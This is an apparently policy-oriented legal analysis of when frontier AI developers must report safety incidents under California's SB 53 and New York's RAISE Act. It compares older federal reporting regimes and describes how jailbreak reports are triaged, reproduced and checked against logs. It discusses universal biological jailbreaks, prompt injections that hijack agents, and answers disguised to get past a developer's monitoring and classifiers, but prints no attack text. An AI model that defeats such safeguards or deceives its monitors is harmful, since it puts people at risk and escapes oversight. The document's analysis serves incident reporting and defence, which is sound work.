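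After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report's observation that governments in other fields collect reports of "near misses" as well as accidents. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before any attacker does is a good example of a near miss. The September amendments instead moved the bill towards incidents that had caused harm.

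Most members of the Legislature may not have thought about safeguards at all. In both analyses, the committee compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, which still had its failed-controls clause, and told members that the two bills "similarly define the types of risks and critical incidents". A member who relied on that sentence wouldn't have known that the bills differed on failed controls. Members also had little time to find out. The last major amendments were dated September 5, the hearing was on September 11, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

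New York's failed-controls clause had already been enacted when legislators repealed the article that contained it, because Hochul signed the June bill before they amended it. Courts usually assume that legislators who delete words from a statute mean to change the law, so it is very hard to argue that a failed control is still reportable in New York in its own right.

The removal of the increased-risk clause doesn't show that lawmakers considered harmless jailbreaks and decided against requiring reports of them. Route Fifty listed the sponsors' main concessions as a coverage test based on computing cost and a ban on releasing unsafe models. It did report that the legislature's version went further than the final deal by covering threats that a company believed to be imminent. The June bill has no such wording, so Route Fifty may have been loosely describing the increased-risk clause, in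 which case somebody had noticed its removal. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) records that the Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1, but senators were voting on a complete replacement of the law, so the total is little evidence of their view of any one clause.

Lawmakers may drop a clause because they find its wording vague. "Critical failure of any technical or administrative controls," for example, could be read to cover a serious lapse in office security. Lawmakers may also trade one clause for another, or think the remaining text already covers the worst cases. A court usually can't tell which reason mattered, or whether different members had different reasons.

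Removing a broad clause does not necessarily exclude everything it covered. For example, a disguised answer that gets past the developer's monitoring would have counted as a failed control under the June 2025 text, and the deception category may still cover it.

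## How older safety-reporting laws treat unverified outside reports

Neither state's law ended up requiring companies to report failed safeguards as such. Since the 1970s, however, companies in some other industries have had to report dangerous faults even when nobody was hurt. Their regulators have also had to decide what a company must do when an outsider sends it an unverified claim. Four federal regimes, covering suppliers to nuclear plants, sellers of consumer products, manufacturers of medical devices and organisations that hold health records, handle such claims differently.

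A court deciding what "discovering" means in SB 53 may look at how other reporting laws use the word, even though their drafters weren't thinking of chatbots, and New York's DFS office could copy details from those laws into a regulation. To compare them, suppose that each law covered frontier models and that the researcher who found the biological-weapon prompt submits it on Monday. Someone at the company first reads it on Wednesday, and an engineer gets it to work the following Tuesday, with nobody harmed.

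### Nuclear suppliers

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 covers firms that build, run or supply licensed nuclear facilities. Their directors and responsible officers must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately when they obtain information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. A part that looks wrong may turn out to be harmless, so the NRC's regulation, Part 21, splits the process into stages.

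The first stage is discovery, which NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) defines as completing the documentation that first identifies a deviation potentially associated with such a hazard. A deviation is a departure from technical requirements, such as those in a purchase contract. It becomes a defect only if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. The timetable is in eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect and its evaluation*, part of the government's online copy of federal regulations:

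- within 60 days of discovery, the company must finish its evaluation or send the NRC an interim report giving the expected completion date
- within five working days of finishing, it must inform a director or responsible officer of any defect
- within two days of hearing this, the officer must notify the NRC by fax or telephone
- within 30 days of hearing it, the officer must send a written report

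Under Part 21, the 60 days start when the company completes a document of its own, not when it receives an outsider's letter, and there is no fixed limit on the time between the two. A company could therefore try to postpone discovery by writing nothing down, but it would risk breaking a separate duty to have procedures for evaluating deviations as soon as practicable.

Lack of knowledge protects some individuals more than companies. Officers not covered by the NRC's separate rules on deliberate misconduct face a civil penalty only if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify. The penalty provision for licensees has no such condition. The NRC can also act against firms that check ordinary commercial parts for nuclear use if they fail to identify a deviation.

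Outsiders can report a known or suspected defect directly to the NRC, which can then demand more information from the company. If the company's officer knows that someone has already notified the NRC of the defect in writing, the company doesn't have to report it. The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such exception, so a developer would still have to report an incident that a researcher had already described to Cal OES.

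In the researcher's case, the person who reads her submission on Wednesday might file a ticket recording that a safeguard lets through answers it should block. That ticket is arguably the first document to identify the deviation, so the company would then have discovered it. If staff write nothing down until the engineer succeeds, discovery falls on the second Tuesday. If the evaluation takes the full 60 days and finds a defect, the company would notify the NRC about ten weeks after discovery. The company's best defence would be that it had never specified in writing what its model must refuse, so there was no technical requirement to depart from.

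Part 21 also requires a supplier that lacks the means to evaluate a deviation to tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it themselves. SB 53 has no equivalent for a software firm that builds a product on someone else's model and receives a jailbreak report it can't assess. An equivalent rule would require the firm, as the customer, to warn the model's developer.

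### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Act has a broader trigger and a much shorter deadline. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately once it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or is dangerous in certain other ways. CPSC (1974) announced that "immediately" meant within 24 hours.

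The 24 hours start when a company obtains reportable information, which is not always when it receives a complaint. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), companies must weigh customers' complaints, experts' reports, lawsuits and scientific studies, but none of these automatically requires a report. Current CPSC advice gives a company that is truly uncertain a reasonable time to investigate, normally no more than ten working days. After that, the Commission presumes that the company has all the information a prompt and diligent investigation would have produced. The rule on computing time, which LegalFix reproduces, also ordinarily allows at most five days for information to reach the person responsible for reporting.

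A company gains little by ignoring complaints. Under section 1115.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the Commission deems a company to know what it would have learned through "due care to ascertain the truth of complaints". The Act itself defines a knowing violation in similar terms. The company also can't wait for certainty, because its duty to report arises when it receives information from which someone could reasonably conclude that the defect or risk exists.

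Courts have enforced the duty to report based on customers' complaints. In United States v. Mirama Enterprises (2004), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a penalty against a company that was slow to report its juicers after customers complained that the juicers had shattered.

A defect can be reportable before anyone is hurt. One of the Commission's examples is a garage exhaust fan that is advertised as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level but fails to do so. The fan is defective even if no one knows why it failed, because people rely on it to remove the fumes. A safeguard that is supposed to stop a model from helping with biological weapons but doesn't is similar, although most of the people at risk don't use the product.

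A developer would reply that jailbreaking is misuse. In deciding whether a product is defective, the Commission considers the role of misuse but also whether the misuse was foreseeable, and a company that pays a bounty for jailbreaks has foreseen them. The Commission's example of a dangerous product that isn't defective is a knife, which has to be sharp to be useful. That comparison might help a developer whose model gives general chemistry lessons, but it wouldn't help much with a transcript that explains how to make a weapon.

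Under this rule, the engineer's success on the second Tuesday would remove any real doubt, and the report would be due on Wednesday. If nobody ever tried the prompt, the ten working days would run out two weeks after the Wednesday on which someone first read it. The Commission would then presume that the company knew what a test would have shown. Because trying a prompt takes minutes, the Commission could also argue for a much earlier date, so the company would gain very little by not testing.

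The Commission's staff advise companies to report when in doubt. Many reports lead to no corrective action, so companies have less to fear from reporting when they are unsure.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device manufacturers longer to report, but weaker evidence can start the period. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days after the day it receives or otherwise becomes aware of information, "from any source", that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. The event can be a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

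In *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a guidance document that doesn't bind courts, FDA generally considers a manufacturer aware as soon as any employee is, so a sales representative who hears of an injury from a nurse can start the 30 days. The company must evaluate every complaint, whether it arrives by phone, by email or in a scientific article, even when it doesn't know who sent it. Importers have a similar duty, and eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* lists individuals and scientific literature, "whether published or unpublished", as sources, so a researcher's preprint would count.

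The period falls to five working days if a manager of regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or someone whose job includes collecting or reporting adverse events, learns that a reportable event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The 30-day period can start when any employee learns of the event.

FDA sets no separate period for investigation. The regulation counts the 30 days from when a manufacturer becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, so a careful manufacturer would assume that the investigation uses up part of that time. Read alone, the guidance could suggest that the 30 days start after the investigation, because it tells companies to investigate unclear complaints in a timely manner and to report within the required time once they determine that an event is reportable.

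The manufacturer must include in its report whatever it could learn by contacting the person who reported the event or by testing the device, so failing to ask questions doesn't excuse gaps. But this requirement doesn't move the start of the 30 days back to when a better investigation would have uncovered the event.

The researcher's transcript fits the malfunction half of the rule. A malfunction includes a device's failure to perform as intended. FDA presumes a malfunction will recur, and the manufacturer must report it if the chance of a resulting death or serious injury is "not remote". FDA excuses a report when user error is the only cause, the device has no other performance problem, and nobody has died or suffered a serious injury. That exception would not apply here, because a model that answers a question it should refuse has a performance problem. The report would be due 30 days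 after Wednesday, or 30 days after Monday if the company "received" the information when the submission arrived. The engineer's test would probably not affect the date, because a full transcript and a prompt anyone can try already suggest a malfunction.

The anonymous email claiming more than fifty deaths, with nothing attached, is a harder case. The phrase "reasonably suggests" covers opinions as well as facts, but they must be enough to reasonably conclude that the device may have contributed to the event. A stranger's bare claim probably isn't enough. The company would still have to evaluate the claim using the information reasonably available to it, and keep a record if it decided not to report. Neither state's reporting section requires a developer to do this. FDA has since replaced the complaint-handling regulation that the guidance cites, effective February 2026, but considers the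 new requirements substantially similar.

### Health records

Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, hospitals and insurers must notify people after a breach of their health information. A contractor that discovers a breach must notify the hospital or insurer it works for. Unlike SB 53, eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) defines discovery as the first day that an organisation knows of a breach, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The knowledge of any member of its workforce or agent counts, unless that person committed the breach.

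The hospital or insurer must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days of discovery. If the breach involves 500 or more people, it must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time. In commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS allows a reasonable time to investigate the circumstances, but that time counts toward the 60 days. An organisation that has all the information it needs after a week shouldn't wait until day 60 to notify people.

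Suppose an outsider emails a hospital to say that patients' records are visible on the open web, and nobody opens the message for a month. HIPAA's breach notification rule doesn't mention outside tips, but a diligent hospital would presumably read its email, so HHS could count the 60 days from about when the message arrived. If the outsider instead wrote to a platform that runs the hospital's bug bounty, the platform's knowledge would count as the hospital's if the platform was its agent under federal common law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't settle whether a platform's knowledge counts as the developer's.

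The rule also puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which must presume that an improper use or disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information has been compromised. The assessment must consider at least what information was involved, who received it, whether they actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

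This regime is closer to SB 53 than the other three are because it covers events, not weaknesses. A flaw that could have let someone reach health records is not a breach if nobody did. The researcher's biological-weapon prompt would not start a reporting period, since nobody has obtained a patient's information.

If she had instead jailbroken a hospital's assistant and made it reveal a real patient's records, her test would itself be the improper disclosure. The hospital would have to notify the patient unless it could show a low probability that the records had been compromised, perhaps because she had seen only one record, reported it immediately and deleted her copy. By contrast, SB 53's deception category excludes deceptive behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

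### The European Union's serious-incident rule

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category closer to SB 53's frontier models, Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. An outsider's message could make a provider aware of an incident, but the Act doesn't define awareness, so some of the same questions arise as with "discovering". The researcher's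 prompt wouldn't be enough, because a serious incident has to lead to death, serious harm to health or another listed harm.

### How far a California court could borrow these rules

| Regime | What starts the period | Time to investigate | Does ignorance excuse the company? | When the researcher's prompt would be reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear suppliers | Completing the first document that identifies a deviation | 60 days, or an interim report | Partly; it must have procedures for evaluation | About ten weeks after discovery, at the latest |
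| Consumer products | Obtaining information that reasonably supports a conclusion of danger | Normally up to 10 working days | Not if due care would have revealed the facts | The day after the engineer succeeds, or earlier |
| Medical devices | Any employee learning of information that reasonably suggests an event | Within the 30 days | Rarely, once any employee has the information | 30 days after Monday or Wednesday |
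| Health records | Knowing of a breach, or when diligence would have revealed it | Within the 60 days | Not if diligence would have revealed the breach | Never, since nobody obtained health information |
| SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | No separate period | Disputed | Probably never, since nobody was harmed |

These laws define "discovery" differently, so a court has no common meaning to carry over to SB 53. Under the nuclear rule, a company discovers a problem when it finishes documenting it, while under the health rule it can be treated as having discovered a problem before anyone there notices it. A developer would cite the nuclear rule, and California's Attorney General would cite the health rule. Each definition was written for its own regime, and the California Legislature didn't define the term in SB 53.

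The Attorney General could still argue for the constructive-knowledge reading of "discovering". Regulators of consumer products and health records don't let a company benefit from failing to look, and SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally favours the same approach. But Congress and the agencies wrote the diligence standard into those rules, and California's lawmakers left it out of SB 53 despite having decades of examples to copy.

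California's general data-breach statute may be a better guide than any federal rule. It requires businesses to disclose a breach after "discovery or notification of the breach", which suggests that being told about a breach is different from discovering it. If SB 53 makes the same distinction, receiving an outsider's report is not discovery, although the developer may well discover the incident when it checks the report. This is modest evidence because the two terms may overlap.

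The consumer and device rules also rely on agencies to supply details. The Commission could decide that ten working days is normally long enough to investigate, and FDA could decide that any employee's awareness is enough. A court is poorly placed to set such details for AI developers, and Cal OES has no general power to write rules on this. Federal guidance on consumer products and medical devices is at most an example of what a sensible regulator considers reasonable.

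A bigger obstacle is the difference in what companies must report. The nuclear, consumer and device rules cover faults that have hurt nobody, so an outsider who demonstrates a fault may have given the company most of what it needs to report. Under SB 53, the same demonstration usually shows a weakness, not an incident. Even if a court borrowed the diligence standard, it would ask what a careful developer would have found in its logs after reading the prompt. In the researcher's case, the developer would have found nothing, so the reporting period would not begin.

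A court could more safely borrow smaller points. Under the consumer rule, companies can't wait for certainty, which supports the view that discovery comes before the lawyers' final conclusion. The rule's time limits of ten working days plus 24 hours usually add up to 15 calendar days, which matches California's deadline. The match is probably a coincidence, but the limits show that a regulator has thought it practical to investigate a safety complaint and report it in that time.

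The device rules could also help interpret "serious" injury, which SB 53 does not define. FDA counts an injury as serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment or damage. In a 2009 case brought by the manufacturer TMJ Implants, a federal appeals court agreed that complications some might think clinically insignificant can count when they require interventions such as antibiotics or further surgery. If 60 people inhaled a toxin and needed drugs to prevent permanent lung damage, this definition would count all 60 as seriously injured.

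New York has more room to borrow from these older laws. Its reasonable-belief trigger resembles the consumer and device standards, so decisions about when complaints were strong enough to require a report could help a court there. But New York requires a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while FDA's standard requires only that a device may have contributed to harm. The DFS office could also try to copy the Commission's presumption by regulation. A developer that received a credible claim of serious harm would then have a fixed time to investigate, after which the office would presume that it had learned what a diligent investigation would have shown. A developer might challenge such a rule as exceeding the statute, because the statutory deadline runs from when the developer actually learns the facts.

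## How developers receive and verify jailbreak reports

When a developer knows enough to report an incident depends a good deal on what its staff do after an outsider's message arrives. A thorough check of a jailbreak claim has six steps:

- intake, when the message reaches someone whose job is to read it
- triage, when that person decides how urgent it looks and who should handle it
- reproduction, when engineers try to get the same result
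- a breadth test, which shows whether the method works on many harmful requests or only one
- expert judgement on whether the output would really help someone do harm
- a search of usage logs for people who used the method before the developer knew of it

Developers use reproduction, the breadth test and expert judgement to assess how severe the weakness is, and they can search their logs to find out whether anyone has used it. Both states' definitions depend mostly on harm that has already happened, so the log search is the step that can show whether a flaw has led to a reportable incident. A developer that skips it can confirm a bypass and give it the highest severity rating without knowing whether it has to report it.

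### Where the report arrives

The researcher with the biological-weapon prompt used a bounty programme. Many people who find a jailbreak can't, because the big developers' programmes are narrow.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that aren't ordinary security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections that hijack someone's AI agent but excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns on particular harms. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological campaign into an ongoing private programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the company's whole preset biological test. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

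Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has similar terms. Anthropic runs the programme through HackerOne, a bounty platform, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous use. Anthropic also wants the programme to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. But outsiders have to apply and wait for an invitation before submitting anything, which doesn't suit someone who has just come across a dangerous prompt on a forum. Anthropic also takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, through another HackerOne programme.

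Google's bounty for AI flaws, announced in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, though Google still encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google explained an earlier exclusion of jailbreaks in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, saying that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, that duplicates are hard to identify, and that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. The point about sessions is fair when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not for the biological-weapon prompt, which puts people outside the conversation at risk.

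| Programme | Jailbreaks it covers | Highest payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None | No figure in the announcement | No rule in the announcement |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal ones that defeat a preset biological test | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal ones that give detailed biological help | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
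| Google, AI bounty | None | $20,000, for other flaws | Reasonable notice before publication |

OpenAI's announcements and Anthropic's terms give no response time and do not mention SB 53. A researcher can't tell from them when someone will read her report, or whether that person will know that a state deadline could depend on it.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak without first joining a private bounty programme would probably write to the general contact address that SB 53 requires, where reports are more likely to get stuck. Whoever reads that inbox may mostly handle billing questions and not recognise a working biological jailbreak, or may reply that jailbreaks are out of scope and close the ticket. A sensible company would forward any message that mentions weapons, injuries or other people using the jailbreak to its on-call safety staff, whichever channel it came through. It would do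 the same with out-of-scope bounty submissions.

The secrecy terms could also affect whether the state learns of a jailbreak. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say publicly that it exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The published terms make no exception for public authorities. A participant who sent her prompt to Cal OES could therefore be in breach, though a court might well refuse to enforce the agreement against someone warning the state of a danger to life. Google is less restrictive, asking researchers for reasonable notice before they publish and adding that "we buy bugs, not silence".

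### What developers have published about incident response

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer can meet this requirement without naming a deadline, a responsible person or a test for when it has discovered an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published very different amounts of detail about their approaches.

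OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, covers potential incidents that "both internal and external actors" discover. It lists the channels that may reveal them: automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on or off OpenAI's own platform. An internal plan sets out how staff decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Investigators look for the root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also checks whether the law requires a report and, if so, gathers the relevant information for the authorities "within the required deadlines".

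The framework does not specify when OpenAI considers those deadlines to start. It refers to incidents OpenAI has determined to be reportable, which resembles New York's determination trigger. If OpenAI waited for that determination, it could miss New York's earlier trigger, reasonable belief. The framework's introduction lists the California and EU rules it is meant to satisfy but not New York's, so OpenAI may revise it for January.

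Two details in the framework could confuse the staff who apply it. OpenAI's internal plan defines "AI safety incident" broadly, for operational decisions, and includes events that neither state requires it to report. A ticket labeled "incident" is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had discovered a critical safety incident, although a prosecutor would certainly cite it. The framework also gives more than 50 deaths as an example of severe harm, whereas SB 53 counts serious injuries too. OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it includes catastrophic risks as California defines them, so the shorter description probably has no legal effect. But a triage worker who remembered only that description might fail to escalate an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody.

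OpenAI describes its escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The rotations matter because a 72-hour deadline keeps running over weekends.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps its legal compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said it would use the document to comply with SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what the company thinks best practice should be. The announcement gives no procedure or timetable for responding to incidents.

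Google appears not to have written a separate compliance document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, tentatively welcomes that choice but finds the framework's new governance section thin, since Google does not say who makes which decisions or how escalation works. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) never uses the term "critical safety incident". It lists jailbreak detection and patching, account moderation and bug bounties among possible safeguards, and refers to the "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" in its risk areas. It is debatable whether that phrase is enough to describe an approach, and an outsider can't learn from it what Google would do with her report.

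### How many reports turn out to be valid

Triage staff have good reason to be sceptical of any single report. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bounty, to October 2024. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate Google says was similar across its wider bounty programme.

The figure is Google's own count, and jailbreaks were out of scope, so most of the reports presumably concerned other flaws. A report can also be accurate without leading to a change, for instance if the problem is minor or Google already knew about it. Google didn't say how long its checks took. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products, compared with just over $50,000 in the first year. So the number of valid reports has probably grown, although larger rewards could explain some of the increase in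 payments.

Even so, if five in six reports lead to nothing, it is hard to argue that a company learns of a flaw merely by receiving a report of one. The rate gives almost no information about how often a reported jailbreak has already hurt someone. That share is presumably far smaller, and triage staff could easily come to think it isn't worth asking whether anyone was hurt.

### Reproducing the bypass

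Testing a reported prompt is often simple, but Google found that its staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently to the same question. Developers also adjust their models over time, so a weakness can disappear and return. Even the same model can give different answers under identical conditions, and Google's staff couldn't always tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour occurred about once in a hundred attempts.

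Reproducing a rare bypass can take hundreds of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of at least one success, an engineer needs 5 attempts if the bypass works half the time, 29 if it works one time in ten, and 299 if it works one time in a hundred. A script can make 299 attempts quickly, but an engineer who tries the prompt only ten times by hand has about a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-hundred bypass.

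An attacker who retries a bypass that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold is a reasonable way to limit the number of payments, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether to look for victims, since one success can be enough to give a hospital patient the wrong dose.

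Much of the trouble with reproduction comes from missing information, and a standard form for AI flaw reports would help. Based on the problems Google describes, it should ask for:

- the exact model, product and date
- the whole conversation, including earlier messages
- any system prompt (standing instructions that a business gives the model) and settings
- how many times the sender tried the method and how often it worked

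Google has said it will look for safe ways to collect the technical details it needs while protecting users' privacy. Because of the reporting laws, the report form should also ask whether the sender has seen anyone else use the jailbreak and whether anyone has been hurt. A bounty programme has little reason to ask either question, but triage staff could use the answers to decide whether to go straight to the logs.

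### Testing breadth and judging real help

Bounties for biological jailbreaks focus on breadth because a jailbreak that works on everything is more worrying than one that works on a single question. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI asked for one prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Anthropic gives accepted participants its own set of harmful biological questions. With a fixed set, staff can run a submitted method against every question and count the answers, which should take hours rather than days.

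Somebody still has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Developers can give this job to an automated grader, a model that reads answers and marks them, but a grader can mistake confident nonsense for real help and can miss help in an unfamiliar form, so its verdict on any one answer is weak evidence. Suppose engineers make 299 attempts with a bypass that works one time in a hundred, and the grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful. It would flag about three real successes and six false ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, but an expert would have to read only nine answers instead of 299.

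Biologists, chemists or security specialists need to judge whether a harmful-looking answer would really help an attacker. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and makes the decision at its own discretion.

For cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic has published a draft severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Staff score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works on, how little effort a working attack takes, and how easily an attacker could find the method. The total score sets a provisional level, which staff may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, staff rate it CJS-0 without scoring the other three. Anthropic hopes that developers and governments will use a common scale when they discuss jailbreaks.

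A shared scale would be useful, but none of the four scores depends on whether anyone has used the jailbreak. The score for ease of attack comes closest to the statutory definition, because it rises when the model does more of the work, and SB 53 covers cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight. The score for finding the method is zero if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential, which makes sense as a forecast of risk but would be misleading for an incident if an attacker had found the same method independently.

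Anthropic also measures an attacker's gain against the tools available when staff make the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. To judge whether a model contributed to a past attack, however, staff should compare it with the tools available at the time of the attack.

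The bounty and the statute therefore give different weight to the same facts:

| Fact about the report | Effect on a bounty | Effect on whether there is an incident |
|---|---|---|
| The method answers one of five test questions | Partial award at most | None, if that answer was the one an attacker needed |
| The model or product is out of scope | Usually no payment | None, if the model is a frontier model |
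| The method works one time in a hundred | May fail the programme's test | None, if it worked once and someone was hurt |
| Someone used the method in an attack that injured 60 people | No part of the published criteria | May decide the matter |

The spring version of OpenAI's biological programme covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, and testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. A jailbreak of the same model in another product, or in August, would not have earned a reward under those terms, but it could still have contributed to an incident if people were still using the model.

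Staff can also ask the right question about severity without settling the legal question. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and another Anthropic model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report of one and concluded that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, widely offered the same level of capability. That is a good reason for a low rating on Anthropic's own scale, but it doesn't help with SB 53's exclusion for public information, which doesn't cover information available only from other foundation models.

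According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Negotiation presumably took up more of that time than testing did. Still, a developer can't count on outsiders agreeing about a jailbreak's severity within 15 days, and it shouldn't wait for them to agree before deciding whether to report.

### Searching the logs

An analyst would normally begin by searching for the exact text of the submitted prompt, which finds people who copied it. To find people who reworded it, the analyst can search for answers similar to the one in the researcher's transcript, since the dangerous information probably varies less than the wording of the request.

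A broad search can produce many false alarms. If a developer has stored a billion conversations and uses a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, the search would flag 10,000 harmless conversations. At three minutes each, a reviewer would need 500 hours to read them, or about twelve working weeks. Narrowing the search by date, account or a distinctive phrase could leave few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. An outsider who supplies the exact prompt and the date she first saw it therefore saves the developer more time at this stage than at any other.

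The analyst also has to separate testers from attackers, because the researcher's own attempts will be in the logs. Anthropic makes this easier by giving participants in its bounty a separate model alias, a name that connects them to the same model and classifiers its customers use. The alias is limited to authorised testing, so conversations that match the reported jailbreak but didn't use the alias deserve a closer look.

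A search of the logs may turn up a curious student, a novelist doing research or someone seriously trying to make a weapon. The logs can't show whether anyone was hurt, so the analyst has to compare dates, places and substances with news reports or ask the police. OpenAI's framework allows for this by including off-platform activity and press enquiries among its sources. If the conversations match an attack, the developer probably has the facts it needs for both laws. For the deception category, the logs alone may be enough.

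Sometimes the developer's monitoring will have flagged the attacker before the outside report arrives. OpenAI's spring bounty, for example, required a method that didn't trigger moderation, so a method that triggered it would fail the challenge but leave a record of the alert. Legally, an unread alert is much like an unopened email, though it would be stronger evidence of what a diligent company would have discovered.

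An empty search result doesn't prove that nobody used the method. The developer may have deleted older conversations, or a business customer's contract may prevent it from keeping that customer's conversations. If the developer has publicly released a model's weights, it has no logs of what people do with the model on their own computers. The police, the press and outside researchers are likely to learn of an attack using such a model before the developer does.

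### How long verification takes

The companies' published terms and frameworks give no times for these steps, so the figures below are estimates. The quick case assumes that a credible researcher sends a complete report of a reliable jailbreak to a company that has prepared for such reports. The slow case assumes an incomplete report, a less reliable jailbreak and a company that first has to find the right people.

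| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Delay that preparation can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | 2 hours | 3 days | The report sits in a general inbox over a weekend |
| Reproduction | 1 hour | 3 days | Staff have to ask for the model version and full conversation |
| Breadth test | 3 hours | 2 days | Nobody has prepared a set of questions |
| Expert judgement | 4 hours | 4 days | The company has no specialist available |
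| Log search | 6 hours | 5 days | Analysts have no way to narrow the search |

If the company does the steps one after another, they take 16 hours of work, or two working days, in the quick case and 17 days in the slow case. Two weeks is therefore just about enough for most reports, but 72 hours is enough only for good ones.

These steps can overlap, though, because an analyst with the exact prompt can search the logs while engineers are still trying to reproduce the result. If the search began as soon as triage ended, the company in the slow case would know after only eight days whether anyone had used the method. The developer in the earlier worked timeline lost eight days by testing the prompt first. Whether or not such a delay is deliberate, searching early takes little effort when the prompt is specific.

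On the best reading of both laws, most of this work comes before the deadline starts, because the period will often begin only when the developer matches its logs to an attack. The developer must still find out how many of the injuries were serious and how much the model contributed. New York's three days may not be enough to settle either question, so the first report there may have to be incomplete. California's 15 days give the developer far more time, unless a court counts them from an earlier date. A slow search of the logs could then use up the period before the developer knows it has begun.

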